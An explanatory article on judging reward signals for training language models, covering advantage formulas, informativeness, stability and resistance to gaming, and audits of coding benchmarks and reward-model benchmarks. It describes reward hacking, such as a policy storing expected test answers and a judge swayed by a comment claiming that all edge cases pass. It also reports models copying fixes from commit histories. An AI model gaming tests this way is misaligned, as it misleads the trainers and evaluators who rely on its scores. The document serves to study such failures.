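# How to measure the quality of a reward signal: informativeness, stability and resistance to gaming

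## What is a reward signal, and what makes one good?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result. Training then makes the kinds of action that earned high rewards more frequent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that starts out switching a heater on and off at random and earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature. Over many rounds, it learns from the points alone to switch the heater on when the room is cold.

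Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, then usually train it to imitate good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the "action" is a whole answer to a prompt, and the score normally comes once, at the end. The same is often true when a model works through a long task with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The reward signal is therefore a single number that has to summarize everything good or bad about a long program or chain of reasoning. The target capability is the skill the trainers want the model to gain, and the reward can increase without that skill improving.

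### From scores to updates

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. For each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output, and sampling from those probabilities produces an answer. One complete attempt is called a rollout. A training step takes a prompt, samples several rollouts from the policy, and scores each one. It then adjusts the policy so that rollouts that score above average become more probable and those that score below average become less probable. The next step starts from this slightly changed policy.

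The distance between a rollout's score and the average for its prompt is the advantage. Its sign sets the direction of the adjustment and its size sets the strength. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used recipe for computing it, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For a group of $G$ rollouts with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

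where $\bar r$ is the group's average score and $s$ is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs for each mathematics question. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), typically trains a second network of comparable size to predict the expected score, and the group average makes that network unnecessary.

A close relative, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), compares each score with the average of the other rollouts in the group and skips the division:

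$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

*Back to Basics* (2024) applied the leave-one-out method to training on human feedback and reported better results than with PPO. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the procedure step by step and notes that its advantage estimate is unbiased. Lambert shows that the leave-one-out advantage equals $G/(G-1)$ times the difference between the score and the full group average. Apart from this constant factor, GRPO's advantage differs only in being divided by the standard deviation.

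Both formulas use only the differences between scores within a group, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the advantages. If every rollout gets the same score, the advantages are all zero and the prompt contributes nothing to learning, "however many of those rollouts were wrong" (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026).

Trainers rarely possess a score that captures exactly what they want. They train on a stand-in, the proxy reward, and hope that true performance rises along with it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the usual objective in this form:

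$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r_{\text{proxy}}(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an output, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the policy before training. The objective is the average proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It does not include true performance, which is the same average computed with the true reward instead of the proxy.

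The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over outputs the trained policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's current probability to its starting probability. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the policy now often produces outputs that it rarely produced at the start. For example, if training doubles the share of one kind of answer from 3/8 to 6/8 without changing the relative probabilities of answers within each kind, the divergence is 0.75 × ln 2 + 0.25 × ln 0.4, or about 0.29. With $\lambda$ at 0.04, the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, the formula above would subtract about 0.012 for that change, while average reward would rise by 0.375 if answers of that kind score 1 and all others score 0. The penalty depends only on the size of the divergence,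 so it would be the same for an equal shift towards faulty answers. Some trainers omit the penalty.

### Where the scores come from

Three kinds of grader supply most rewards for language models. Take a user who writes, the evening before a presentation, that they are panicking. One reply is blunt and another is warm and practical. Most people would struggle to mark either out of ten but can easily say which they prefer. A reward model is a network that learns from many thousands of such choices. It gives each reply a score, and its training fits the scores to the formula

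$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

A gap of 1.5 points corresponds to an 82% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring reply. The formula uses only the gap, so a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself.

A verifier marks an output as correct or incorrect. For a school arithmetic problem, a short program can extract the model's final number and compare it with the answer key. For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the model's program on chosen inputs and check the outputs. A verifier is also a proxy, even though engineers call these rewards "verifiable". Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that checkers for mathematics typically ignore the intermediate steps and can misread the format of an answer, while unit tests are inherently incomplete.

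Many requests have no answer key. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. For such requests, trainers can use a judge, a language model that scores the answer against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Lambert's rubric has ten criteria, five of them hard rules and five looser principles. One hard rule is that the answer must include exactly five artefacts, which leaves little room for disagreement. One principle is that the language should be engaging, and two readings of the same answer may well differ on that. Other rubrics weight their criteria, for instance by giving up to five points for an essential fact and deducting one or two for a common mistake.

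### Eight solutions to one coding prompt

Suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value of the sorted list, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even number of entries. The policy produces eight rollouts, A to H. A, B and C are correct. D works on lists of odd length but returns the upper of the two middle values on lists of even length. E to H don't sort the list or fail in some other obvious way.

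A perfect reward gives 1 to A, B and C and 0 to the other five solutions. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so GRPO assigns each correct solution an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29 and each wrong one −0.375/0.484 = −0.77. RLOO assigns them +0.71 and −0.43.

If we replace the perfect reward with a test suite that has five odd-length lists and a time limit, Solution D passes every test. Solution C is correct, but it fails because it takes too long to sort the longest list.

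| Solution | Truly correct | Perfect reward | Advantage | Test suite | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | +1.29 | 1 | +1.29 |
| B | yes | 1 | +1.29 | 1 | +1.29 |
| C | yes | 1 | +1.29 | 0 | −0.77 |
| D | no | 0 | −0.77 | 1 | +1.29 |
| E, F, G, H | no | 0 | −0.77 each | 0 | −0.77 each |

An engineer who watched only the scores could not tell the two rewards apart, because three of eight rollouts pass in both cases and the average and variance are the same. But with two of the eight verdicts wrong, training makes the faulty solution D more likely and the correct solution C less likely. The sum of the advantages of the three correct solutions, which measures the total push in their favour, falls by more than half, from 3.87 to 1.81.

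### Informativeness, stability and resistance to gaming

A reward is informative if its scores separate good performance from bad on the target capability. The eight solutions form fifteen pairs of one correct and one wrong program. The perfect reward scores the correct program higher in all fifteen. The test suite does so in eight, gives both programs the same score in six, and scores the wrong program, D, above the correct one, C, in the last. The suite is still informative because it ranks far more pairs correctly than it reverses, but it is much less informative than the perfect reward.

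A reward signal is stable if it gives the same score to answers of the same quality. You can test this by changing something that shouldn't affect the score, such as when an answer is graded or what its variables are named. Suppose the engineer runs the suite again on a less busy machine and solution C finishes just inside the time limit. Four solutions now pass, the average rises to 0.5, and the advantages become +1.00 for solutions that pass and −1.00 for those that fail. Solution C's advantage rises from −0.77 to +1.00. Solutions A and B drop from +1.29 to +1.00, although neither their code nor their verdicts have changed, because each advantage is calculated from the group's average and spread, so one unstable score affects every other rollout.

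Both of these checks use the policy's current answers, and training changes those answers. Suppose the prompt displays the five test lists. A program could store the five expected medians and look them up, passing every test without computing anything. None of the eight rollouts does this, so the loophole doesn't affect the present sample. But if the policy ever produces such a program, it will score 1, and its advantage will be positive while other rollouts are still failing. Imagine a later sample in which two solutions are correct and six look up stored answers. The average proxy reward has risen from 0.375 to 1.0, while true performance has fallen from 3/8 to 2/8. All eight scores are equal, so the advantages are zero and the reward does nothing to move the policy back toward correct solutions. Researchers call this gaming, or reward hacking. A reward resists gaming to the extent that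 it still separates good outputs from bad ones among the outputs that optimisation makes common.

A reward signal can be informative, stable or resistant to gaming without having the other two properties. Suppose a judge reads programs and gives correct ones 7 out of 10 on average and wrong ones 4. Its scores are informative, but they are not stable if the same program gets anywhere from 3 to 9 on different readings, and not resistant if a code comment claiming that "all edge cases pass" can add several points. A rule that gives one point per line of code is stable, because it always gives the same program the same score. But it carries no information about correctness if correct programs are no longer than wrong ones, and any policy can learn to pad its code. A coin toss is resistant to gaming, since no output raises its expected score, but it is neither informative nor stable.

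Trainers can meet a less extreme version of the coin toss in practice. For example, a test suite might draw a thousand new lists at random, some with millions of entries, and allow a fraction of a second for each. This suite is hard to cheat and quite stable, but if all eight rollouts fail it, it provides no information for training this policy. A stronger policy that passes it in two of eight attempts would learn from it immediately.

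### A property of the reward, the model and the goal together

Informativeness, stability and resistance to gaming all depend on the model being trained as well as on the grader. Razin and colleagues proved this for the speed of learning, in a simplified setting where every output has its own adjustable probability. They constructed two reward models and two families of starting policies such that each reward model improves one family quickly and takes arbitrarily long to improve the other. They also used four public reward models, with scores from 65.4 to 90.9 on the benchmark RewardBench, to train language models from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families. They measured true improvement with a further reward model, which stood in for human preferences. The reward model that produced the largest improvement on this measure varied from one language model to another. The language models had at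 most three billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the finding is about agreement with the stand-in model rather than with people. Even with these limits, the results undermine the idea of a single ranking of reward models.

The harm from a grading error also depends on the policy. Shang and colleagues proved, again in a simplified setting, that wrong scores on outputs the starting policy almost never produces have a negligible effect on training. A policy that rarely writes look-up tables can train on the five-list suite with little risk, but one that often hard-codes answers will find the loophole early. The guarantee covers a fixed length of training, and the outputs must be exponentially rarer for longer runs, so a long run can reach an error that a short one would not.

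The quality of a reward signal depends just as much on the target capability. If the goal is to compute medians correctly, the suite fails one of three right solutions, a false negative rate of 33%, and passes one of five wrong ones, a false positive rate of 20%. If the trainers instead want code that is both correct and fast, solution C counts as a bad answer, and the suite was right to fail it. The false negative rate then drops to zero and the false positive rate to 17%, even though the tests are the same.

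## What should the reward be checked against?

The table in the median example had a column showing which of the eight programs were truly correct, but trainers rarely have this information. They have to find a reference standard, a source of verdicts that they trust more than the reward, because every measure of reward quality compares the reward with such a standard. For instance, you can't calculate a verifier's false positive rate until something other than the verifier has identified the incorrect programs.

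The choice of standard also determines what the comparison measures. Trainers therefore have to define the target capability first by stating which tasks it covers, what counts as success, and which ways of succeeding must not count.

### Fixing real bugs in unfamiliar code

Suppose the goal is a model that "can fix real bugs in unfamiliar code". "Real bugs" suggests faults that users have reported in working software, rather than textbook exercises. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, draws its tasks from such reports in 12 open-source Python projects. Unfamiliarity is harder to guarantee, because language models train on public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt to extract benchmark answers from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details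 of the problem text. Remembered fixes should not count, because they don't show that the model could have found the fix itself.

Copied fixes shouldn't count either. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis dropped a later benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, after it found models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories.

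"Fix" could still mean that the reported fault disappears, or that the people who run the project would accept the change. Visible unit tests are the easiest standard to apply and run in seconds, but a model can consult them while it works and write code that handles only the inputs it sees, like the program with five stored medians. They are a poor check on a reward that uses the same tests, since such a program passes both the reward's tests and the check.

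Hidden tests close that loophole. Each SWE-bench task has some tests that fail until the bug is fixed and others that check that existing features still work. The model can't see any of these tests, and its patch must pass all of them. The tests still cover only what their writers thought of, and the writers were usually checking their own patch. A project's maintainers can judge much more, including whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions, but reviewing each patch takes skilled people's time.

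METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared hidden tests with human review. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The agent's patches passed the original developers' hidden tests in 38% of runs. METR staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 issues and judged none ready to merge, including the four that had passed every test. None of those four included adequate tests, and one got the core function wrong. The reviewers estimated that fixing the four would take 26 minutes on average, while the original developers had averaged 1.3 hours per task. Four patches are far too few to estimate how often a patch that passes the tests is unfit to merge, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

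METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used a better design. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. The corrected acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic pass rate (35 points without the correction), and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

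The choice of standard changes the conclusion a great deal. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes half the time. It was about 50 minutes when judged by the automatic tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. The maintainers objected to some patches only for their code quality, but found that others didn't work. So hidden tests are a tolerable standard for whether a patch fixes the reported fault, but a poor one for whether the project would accept it. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't pass review. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after comments.

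### When the standard is wrong

Maintainers are an imperfect standard too, since the 68% figure comes from patches that the projects had all accepted.

Take a reward that marks outputs right or wrong and is correct 90% of the time. Experts label the same outputs, and 10% of their labels are wrong, independently of the reward's mistakes. The reward and the label agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. In general, if $a$ is the reward's true accuracy and $e$ the error rate of the labels, the measured agreement is

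$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

A perfect reward would score only 90%, so a target of 95% is out of reach. A trainer who knows the label error rate $e$ can recover the true accuracy $a$ from the measured accuracy $m$ using $a = (m-e)/(1-2e)$, which here gives (0.82 − 0.10)/0.80 = 90%.

Label errors also make better and worse rewards harder to tell apart. With 10% label error, rewards that are truly 90% and 95% accurate score 82% and 86%. With 25% label error, they score 70% and 72.5%, and detecting this smaller gap takes many more comparisons.

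METR's division by 0.68 is the same kind of correction but makes a stronger assumption, that maintainers sometimes refuse good patches but never accept bad ones. It turns a raw acceptance rate of 34% into 50%. If maintainers also accepted one bad patch in ten, the corrected rate would be (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 41%. METR's adjusted figures may therefore somewhat overstate the models' performance.

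These corrections fail when the reward and the labels it is checked against make the same mistakes. For right-or-wrong verdicts, agreement equals 1 minus the reward's error rate, minus the labels' error rate, plus twice the share of cases in which both are wrong. The table applies this formula to four rewards, using labels that are wrong 10% of the time.

| Reward | True accuracy | Cases where reward and label are both wrong | Measured agreement |
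|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Errors unrelated to the labels' errors | 90% | 1% | 82% |
| Wrong exactly where the labels are wrong | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Wrong wherever the labels are wrong, and in 5% of cases besides | 85% | 10% | 95% |

The reward in the bottom row is the least accurate of the four, but it scores higher than the perfect one. A trainer who used these labels to choose between the two would pick the wrong reward.

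This circularity arises easily. Suppose the engineer with the median function checks the five-list test suite against a second, hidden suite that also has only odd-length lists and the same time limit. Both suites pass solutions A, B and D and fail the rest, so they agree on all eight programs, but each is right about only six. A single even-length list would expose the problem, however many odd-length lists the suites contained. Comparing the two sets of verdicts can't reveal an error they share, so finding it takes a third check with different weaknesses.

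### What audits of coding tests found

Developers use hidden tests both as rewards and to judge coding ability, so audits of benchmark tests help show how far either use can be trusted. The best-known audits concern SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024. To create it, engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three reviewers per problem, and kept 500 that seemed fair.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of those 500 problems, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they raised. The audit found material flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. For example, one task for the code checker Pylint is to improve its diagrams, but the tests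 import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task does not mention. In another 26, the tests checked features that the task did not mention. For example, a task for the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, so it can't be extended to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, but the auditors didn't examine 362 of those. Selecting problems the model often failed also makes the audit more likely to find tests that reject correct work than tests that accept faulty work, because accepting faulty work lets the model pass.

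METR found much less trouble in a small check of patches that had failed the automatic tests, where maintainers considered the patch valid on only one of 27 issues. The two results are compatible because OpenAI counted tests that *could* reject a correct solution, whereas METR counted correct solutions that the tests actually rejected. A model can fail an unfair test with a patch that is wrong anyway. METR's 27 issues were also not a random sample, and even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be consistent with a true rate as high as 19%.

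OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, withdrew that advice. An automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and past model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspect. Only these received a deeper review. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task in a separate process, which identified 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which lies between the two results.

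That estimate could be wrong in either direction. It counts the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, so it leaves out any faults the filter missed. But the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so the audit doesn't show how often they would call a sound task broken. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI published no verdicts for individual tasks in either audit, which makes the estimate hard for other researchers to check. Ganhotra argues that every benchmark score should come with its audit results, the hidden requirements of its tests, the checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. A trainer who reports that a reward agrees with hidden tests should supply the same information.

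A random sample of tasks can reveal errors that a sample of failed problems would hide. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, which found that lenient tests were a widespread problem. One task requires that users be able to register without an email address, but its tests always supply one. Another has a test that requires incorrect behaviour, because it came from a version of the project that still contained the bug. One person did the audit and relied heavily on a language model's reading of the code.

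Larger studies have looked for lenient tests by writing stricter ones. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) generated tests for code that the existing suites didn't exercise. It then used a language model to write plausible but faulty patches, and added tests to catch those that still passed. Of 11,041 patches by 30 leading agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified, the new tests rejected 2,184, or about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. The earlier *UTBoost* (2025) found only 169 wrongly accepted patches on the same benchmark. The two studies examined different sets of agents, but the number of errors found also depends heavily on how thorough the audit is, and *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for half of the problems, compared with 2% for *UTBoost*.

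Choosing stricter tests also involves deciding what the model should be able to do. One task is to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. The new test uses a password that is not a text string, and 25 patches fail it. The original developers' fix handles that case, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the request doesn't mention it. A trainer who wants robust code will call those patches wrong, but one who wants the request carried out as written might not. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) raises a similar question about whether to run a project's other tests. Running only the test files that the original fix changed inflates scores, but running everything includes tests of coding conventions that don't affect whether the program works.

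How often a benchmark's tests are unfair seems to depend on how it was built. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, checked every scored test in SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded milestones. In 25 milestones, at least one test relied on a name or file path that the task neither stated nor allowed a reader to infer. Parts of the code with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable parts without one. Across four further benchmarks, the problem affected a third or more of tasks where the descriptions came from release notes or AI-written summaries, and almost none where the builders had screened tasks or written them to match the tests. A trainer therefore can't rely on the error rate from a published audit of other tasks and needs to audit the training tasks, preferably using a random sample that includes both passes and failures, since wrong verdicts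 in either direction can misdirect learning.

### Experts, votes, panels and stand-in reward models

Many tasks have no tests, and expert labels are then the obvious standard. They are expensive, since six reviews for each of 138 problems come to 828 reviews, and five for each of 286 tasks come to 1,430. Experts also disagree, as the maintainers' 68% shows, so a trainer who relies on them should have at least some outputs labelled twice. If two labellers agree 73% of the time and make errors independently and at the same rate, each is wrong about 16% of the time, and the formula above can correct for this.

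In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used two standards, chosen to avoid the biases of expert annotators and language-model judges. The first was 16,038 votes by 6,120 members of the public, where each vote was a choice between two chatbot answers. The second was a set of questions with checkable answers. For each question, they sampled 32 responses from the same model and marked them automatically. Votes can cover almost any request, but they record what people like, which may be a confident tone. Automatic marking ignores tone, but it works only where an answer key or test suite exists, and errors in either lead to wrong marks.

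A panel of model judges is cheaper than experts and covers more tasks than tests do. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% when they all make the same errors. Researchers therefore draw the judges from different model families, and have used such panels to check whether a policy is gaming the judge that trains it.

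Judges from different model families may still make the same errors. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked language models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which come from different companies, agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. Measured against the human ratings, the language-model judges he reports on were all between 70% and 74% accurate. Two judges with that accuracy and unrelated errors would agree only about 60% of the time. Mistakes in the human ratings explain part of the gap, because two judges who are both correct can both be marked wrong. But correcting for a 16% error rate among the raters raises the expected agreement to only about 70%. Gehrmann concludes that the two models rely on similar features of the text. This result covers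 one task and one pair of models, but it shows that a panel's independence needs testing. A trainer can test it by comparing the judges' errors on a few hundred outputs that people have labelled carefully.

The cheapest standard is a strong reward model that researchers treat as the truth, as Razin and colleagues did in their training runs. It can score every output at every stage of training, which no group of people could do, and it always gives the same output the same score. Because its scores are correct by definition within the experiment, researchers can measure exactly how far a proxy departs from them.

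Results measured against a stand-in for the real target are hard to carry over to the target itself. One possible stand-in is ArmoRM, a public reward model with eight billion parameters. When Frick and colleagues gave it pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, it scored the correct one higher 61% of the time, and only 54% of the time on programming problems, where chance is 50%. An experiment that treats ArmoRM's scores as the truth would therefore count a proxy as accurate when it favours the same wrong programs and as faulty when it correctly rejects them. Such an experiment can still show how optimisation makes two scoring systems diverge, but its accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well the proxy recognises correct code.

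## Does the reward score good answers above bad ones?

ArmoRM's 61% and 54% are ranking accuracies, the share of pairs in which the reward scores the better answer higher. Ranking accuracy is the most common measure of whether a reward is informative. Trainers also use three others, and the four can give very different results for the same scores.

### Four measures on twelve programs

Suppose a reward model reads a program and returns the probability that it is correct. A trainer runs the model on four programs for each of three coding prompts, and knows from hidden tests that exactly one program per prompt is correct.

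| Prompt | Score of the correct program | Scores of the wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |

To find the ranking accuracy, the trainer compares each correct program with the three wrong ones for the same prompt. The correct program scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, or 89%, where random scores would give 50%. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so a pair scored 0.9 and 0.8 counts the same as a pair scored 0.9 and 0.1.

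Best-of-four accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct program gets the highest of the four scores. Here it is two out of three, or 67%, and random scores would give 25%. Prompt 2 counts as a failure, just as it would if the correct program had come last. The measure therefore suits uses where only the top answer matters, such as showing a user the best of four attempts. Ranking accuracy suits GRPO and RLOO training better, because every score in the group affects the update.

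The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The two answers can come from different prompts, so there are 3 × 9 = 27 pairs. The correct program that scored 0.9 beats all nine wrong ones, and the other two correct ones beat five each, which gives 19/27, or 70%. This is lower than the ranking accuracy because the wrong programs for prompt 1 outscore the correct ones for prompts 2 and 3. That is a problem if trainers apply one cut-off to all prompts, such as keeping every program above 0.55. It doesn't affect GRPO or RLOO, which compare scores only within a prompt. Frick and colleagues rescale each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1 before computing the area, which would raise it to 93% for these twelve programs. Readers therefore learn little from a reported ROC area unless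 they also know how it treats different prompts.

The ROC area of a verifier that only passes or fails answers equals 1 minus the average of its false positive and false negative rates. The five-list test suite for the median function had rates of 20% and 33%, so its area is 0.73.

The fourth measure, calibration, concerns whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. If a reward model is well calibrated, about 80% of the programs that it scores 0.8 are correct. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

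$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The reward model gets 0.228 on the twelve programs, which is worse than the 0.188 that a grader would get by scoring every program 0.25. The reward model is overconfident, since its scores average 0.47 and only a quarter of the programs are correct. Halving all its scores would improve its Brier score to 0.170 without changing the other three measures. GRPO's advantages would stay the same too, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the halving. A grader can get a better Brier score than the original reward model without being able to tell any two programs apart, as the one that scores everything 0.25 does.

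Most reward models' raw scores aren't probabilities, but the preference formula converts the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that the higher-scoring answer is better. Trainers can then compute a Brier score, which is the average squared error of these probabilities. A gap of 1.5 points gives a probability of 82%, so the pair's squared error is 0.03 if the higher-scoring answer is better and 0.67 if it isn't.

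### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a public test with 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the measure is how often the correct answer gets the highest score, so random scores would get 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had typed to chatbots. The researchers checked that none overlapped with twenty widely used evaluations. People wrote a few of the answers, and 20 language models wrote the rest.

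The table gives the domains and the scores of four graders. The first and last graders are reward models, and the other two are general language models used as judges.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | QRM-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | False statements | 84.6 | 75.5 | 73.3 | 78.5 |
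| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule such as "answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 | 54.4 | 37.2 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Wrong result | 77.6 | 89.8 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that they should refuse | 96.7 | 88.1 | 90.3 | 95.8 |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 98.4 | 80.5 | 92.1 | 95.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong, on questions with many right answers | 81.2 | 81.1 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
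| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 | 75.4 | 76.7 |

Skywork-Reward-V2 had the highest average in the paper's revised table, but it scored more than ten points lower on precise instructions than on any other domain. The average weights each domain equally, however many prompts it has, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

Ties covers questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. Part of the score depends on whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, and the rest on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 4.0, "green" 3.5, "violet" 2.5 and "brown" 2.0. Every right answer outscores the wrong one, but the right answers spread over 1.5 points and only 0.5 separates "violet" from "brown". If these were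 four rollouts in GRPO, the average would be 3.0 and "violet" would get an advantage of −0.63, so training would make a correct answer less likely. With scores of 4.0, 3.8, 3.6 and 1.0, the reward model would pass both parts and "violet" would get an advantage of +0.41.

The labels are more reliable in some domains than in others. The researchers checked every example by hand in mathematics, safety and precise instructions. For factuality, GPT-4o labelled the answers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. The researchers dropped the cases where the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total, but any mistakes the models shared remain. Claude had picked the answer labelled correct in every remaining case, yet it scored only 73.3 in this domain as a judge under the benchmark's general instructions. A judge's accuracy evidently depends on its instructions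 as well as on the model.

Best-of-four scores can also hide ties in a judge's ratings. Malik and colleagues tested each judge in two ways, showing it all four answers together or asking it to rate each one separately from 1 to 10, and reported whichever worked better. With separate ratings, judges often gave several answers the same number. Training usually needs a separate score for each rollout, so a judge that does well by comparing answers side by side may be less informative as a reward.

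Some later results are higher. Wizwand's *Reward Modeling*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists an average of 86.5 for another version of the Skywork model. It also lists 92.1 for an entry that is hard to check because it has no model name, and 71 on precise instructions for a grader that uses Qwen3.5-35B. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page covers 188 graders and describes the benchmark as not yet saturated. Averages from different papers may not be comparable, because some papers, such as *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), leave out the Ties category.

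### Natural and planted errors

To get wrong answers for the factuality domain, Malik and colleagues told some models to make subtle mistakes. One of these models wrote that Test cricket has a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes. Other wrong answers are natural errors, which models made without being told to. For example, models called a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80° obtuse, and one justified this by saying that 80° is greater than 90°.

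Malik and colleagues built trial versions of the factuality domain with only natural errors, only planted errors, and both. Natural errors were the hardest for reward models to catch, probably because developers build reward models from language models, so the two tend to get the same facts wrong. A planted error, such as an invented cricket rule, stands out more. The final version still contains more planted errors than natural ones, because natural errors alone gave too few examples.

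Scores in the other domains fit this explanation. Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 98.4 in Focus, where all the wrong answers come from a deliberately altered prompt. It scores 77.6 in mathematics and 66.3 in precise instructions, where all the errors are natural. The domains differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a policy in training makes natural errors, so a test with planted errors will probably make the reward look better than it is.

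Frick and colleagues avoided planted errors in their 2024 benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. Its correctness set is the collection of automatically marked answers mentioned earlier, with 32 from one model for each question. The questions come from five existing tests, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, coding and instruction-following. Four language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, wrote the answers. The researchers discarded questions where a model's answers were all correct or all wrong, since they needed pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. They also discarded most questions with under 10% or over 90% correct answers, partly to exclude lucky guesses. This left 2,555 questions with 81,760 answers, and they drew five pairs from each question.

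Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so a grader can't succeed by recognising the better model's style. This precaution is sensible because Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers from the model they were built on, but it may not matter much in practice. In their trials, the factuality domain was neither clearly harder nor clearly easier when all four answers came from one model.

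The ranking accuracies varied widely between subjects:

| Grader | Knowledge | Mathematics | Science | Coding | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 77% | 79% | 59% | 68% | 62% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 as judge | 81% | 86% | 63% | 54% | 58% | 68% |
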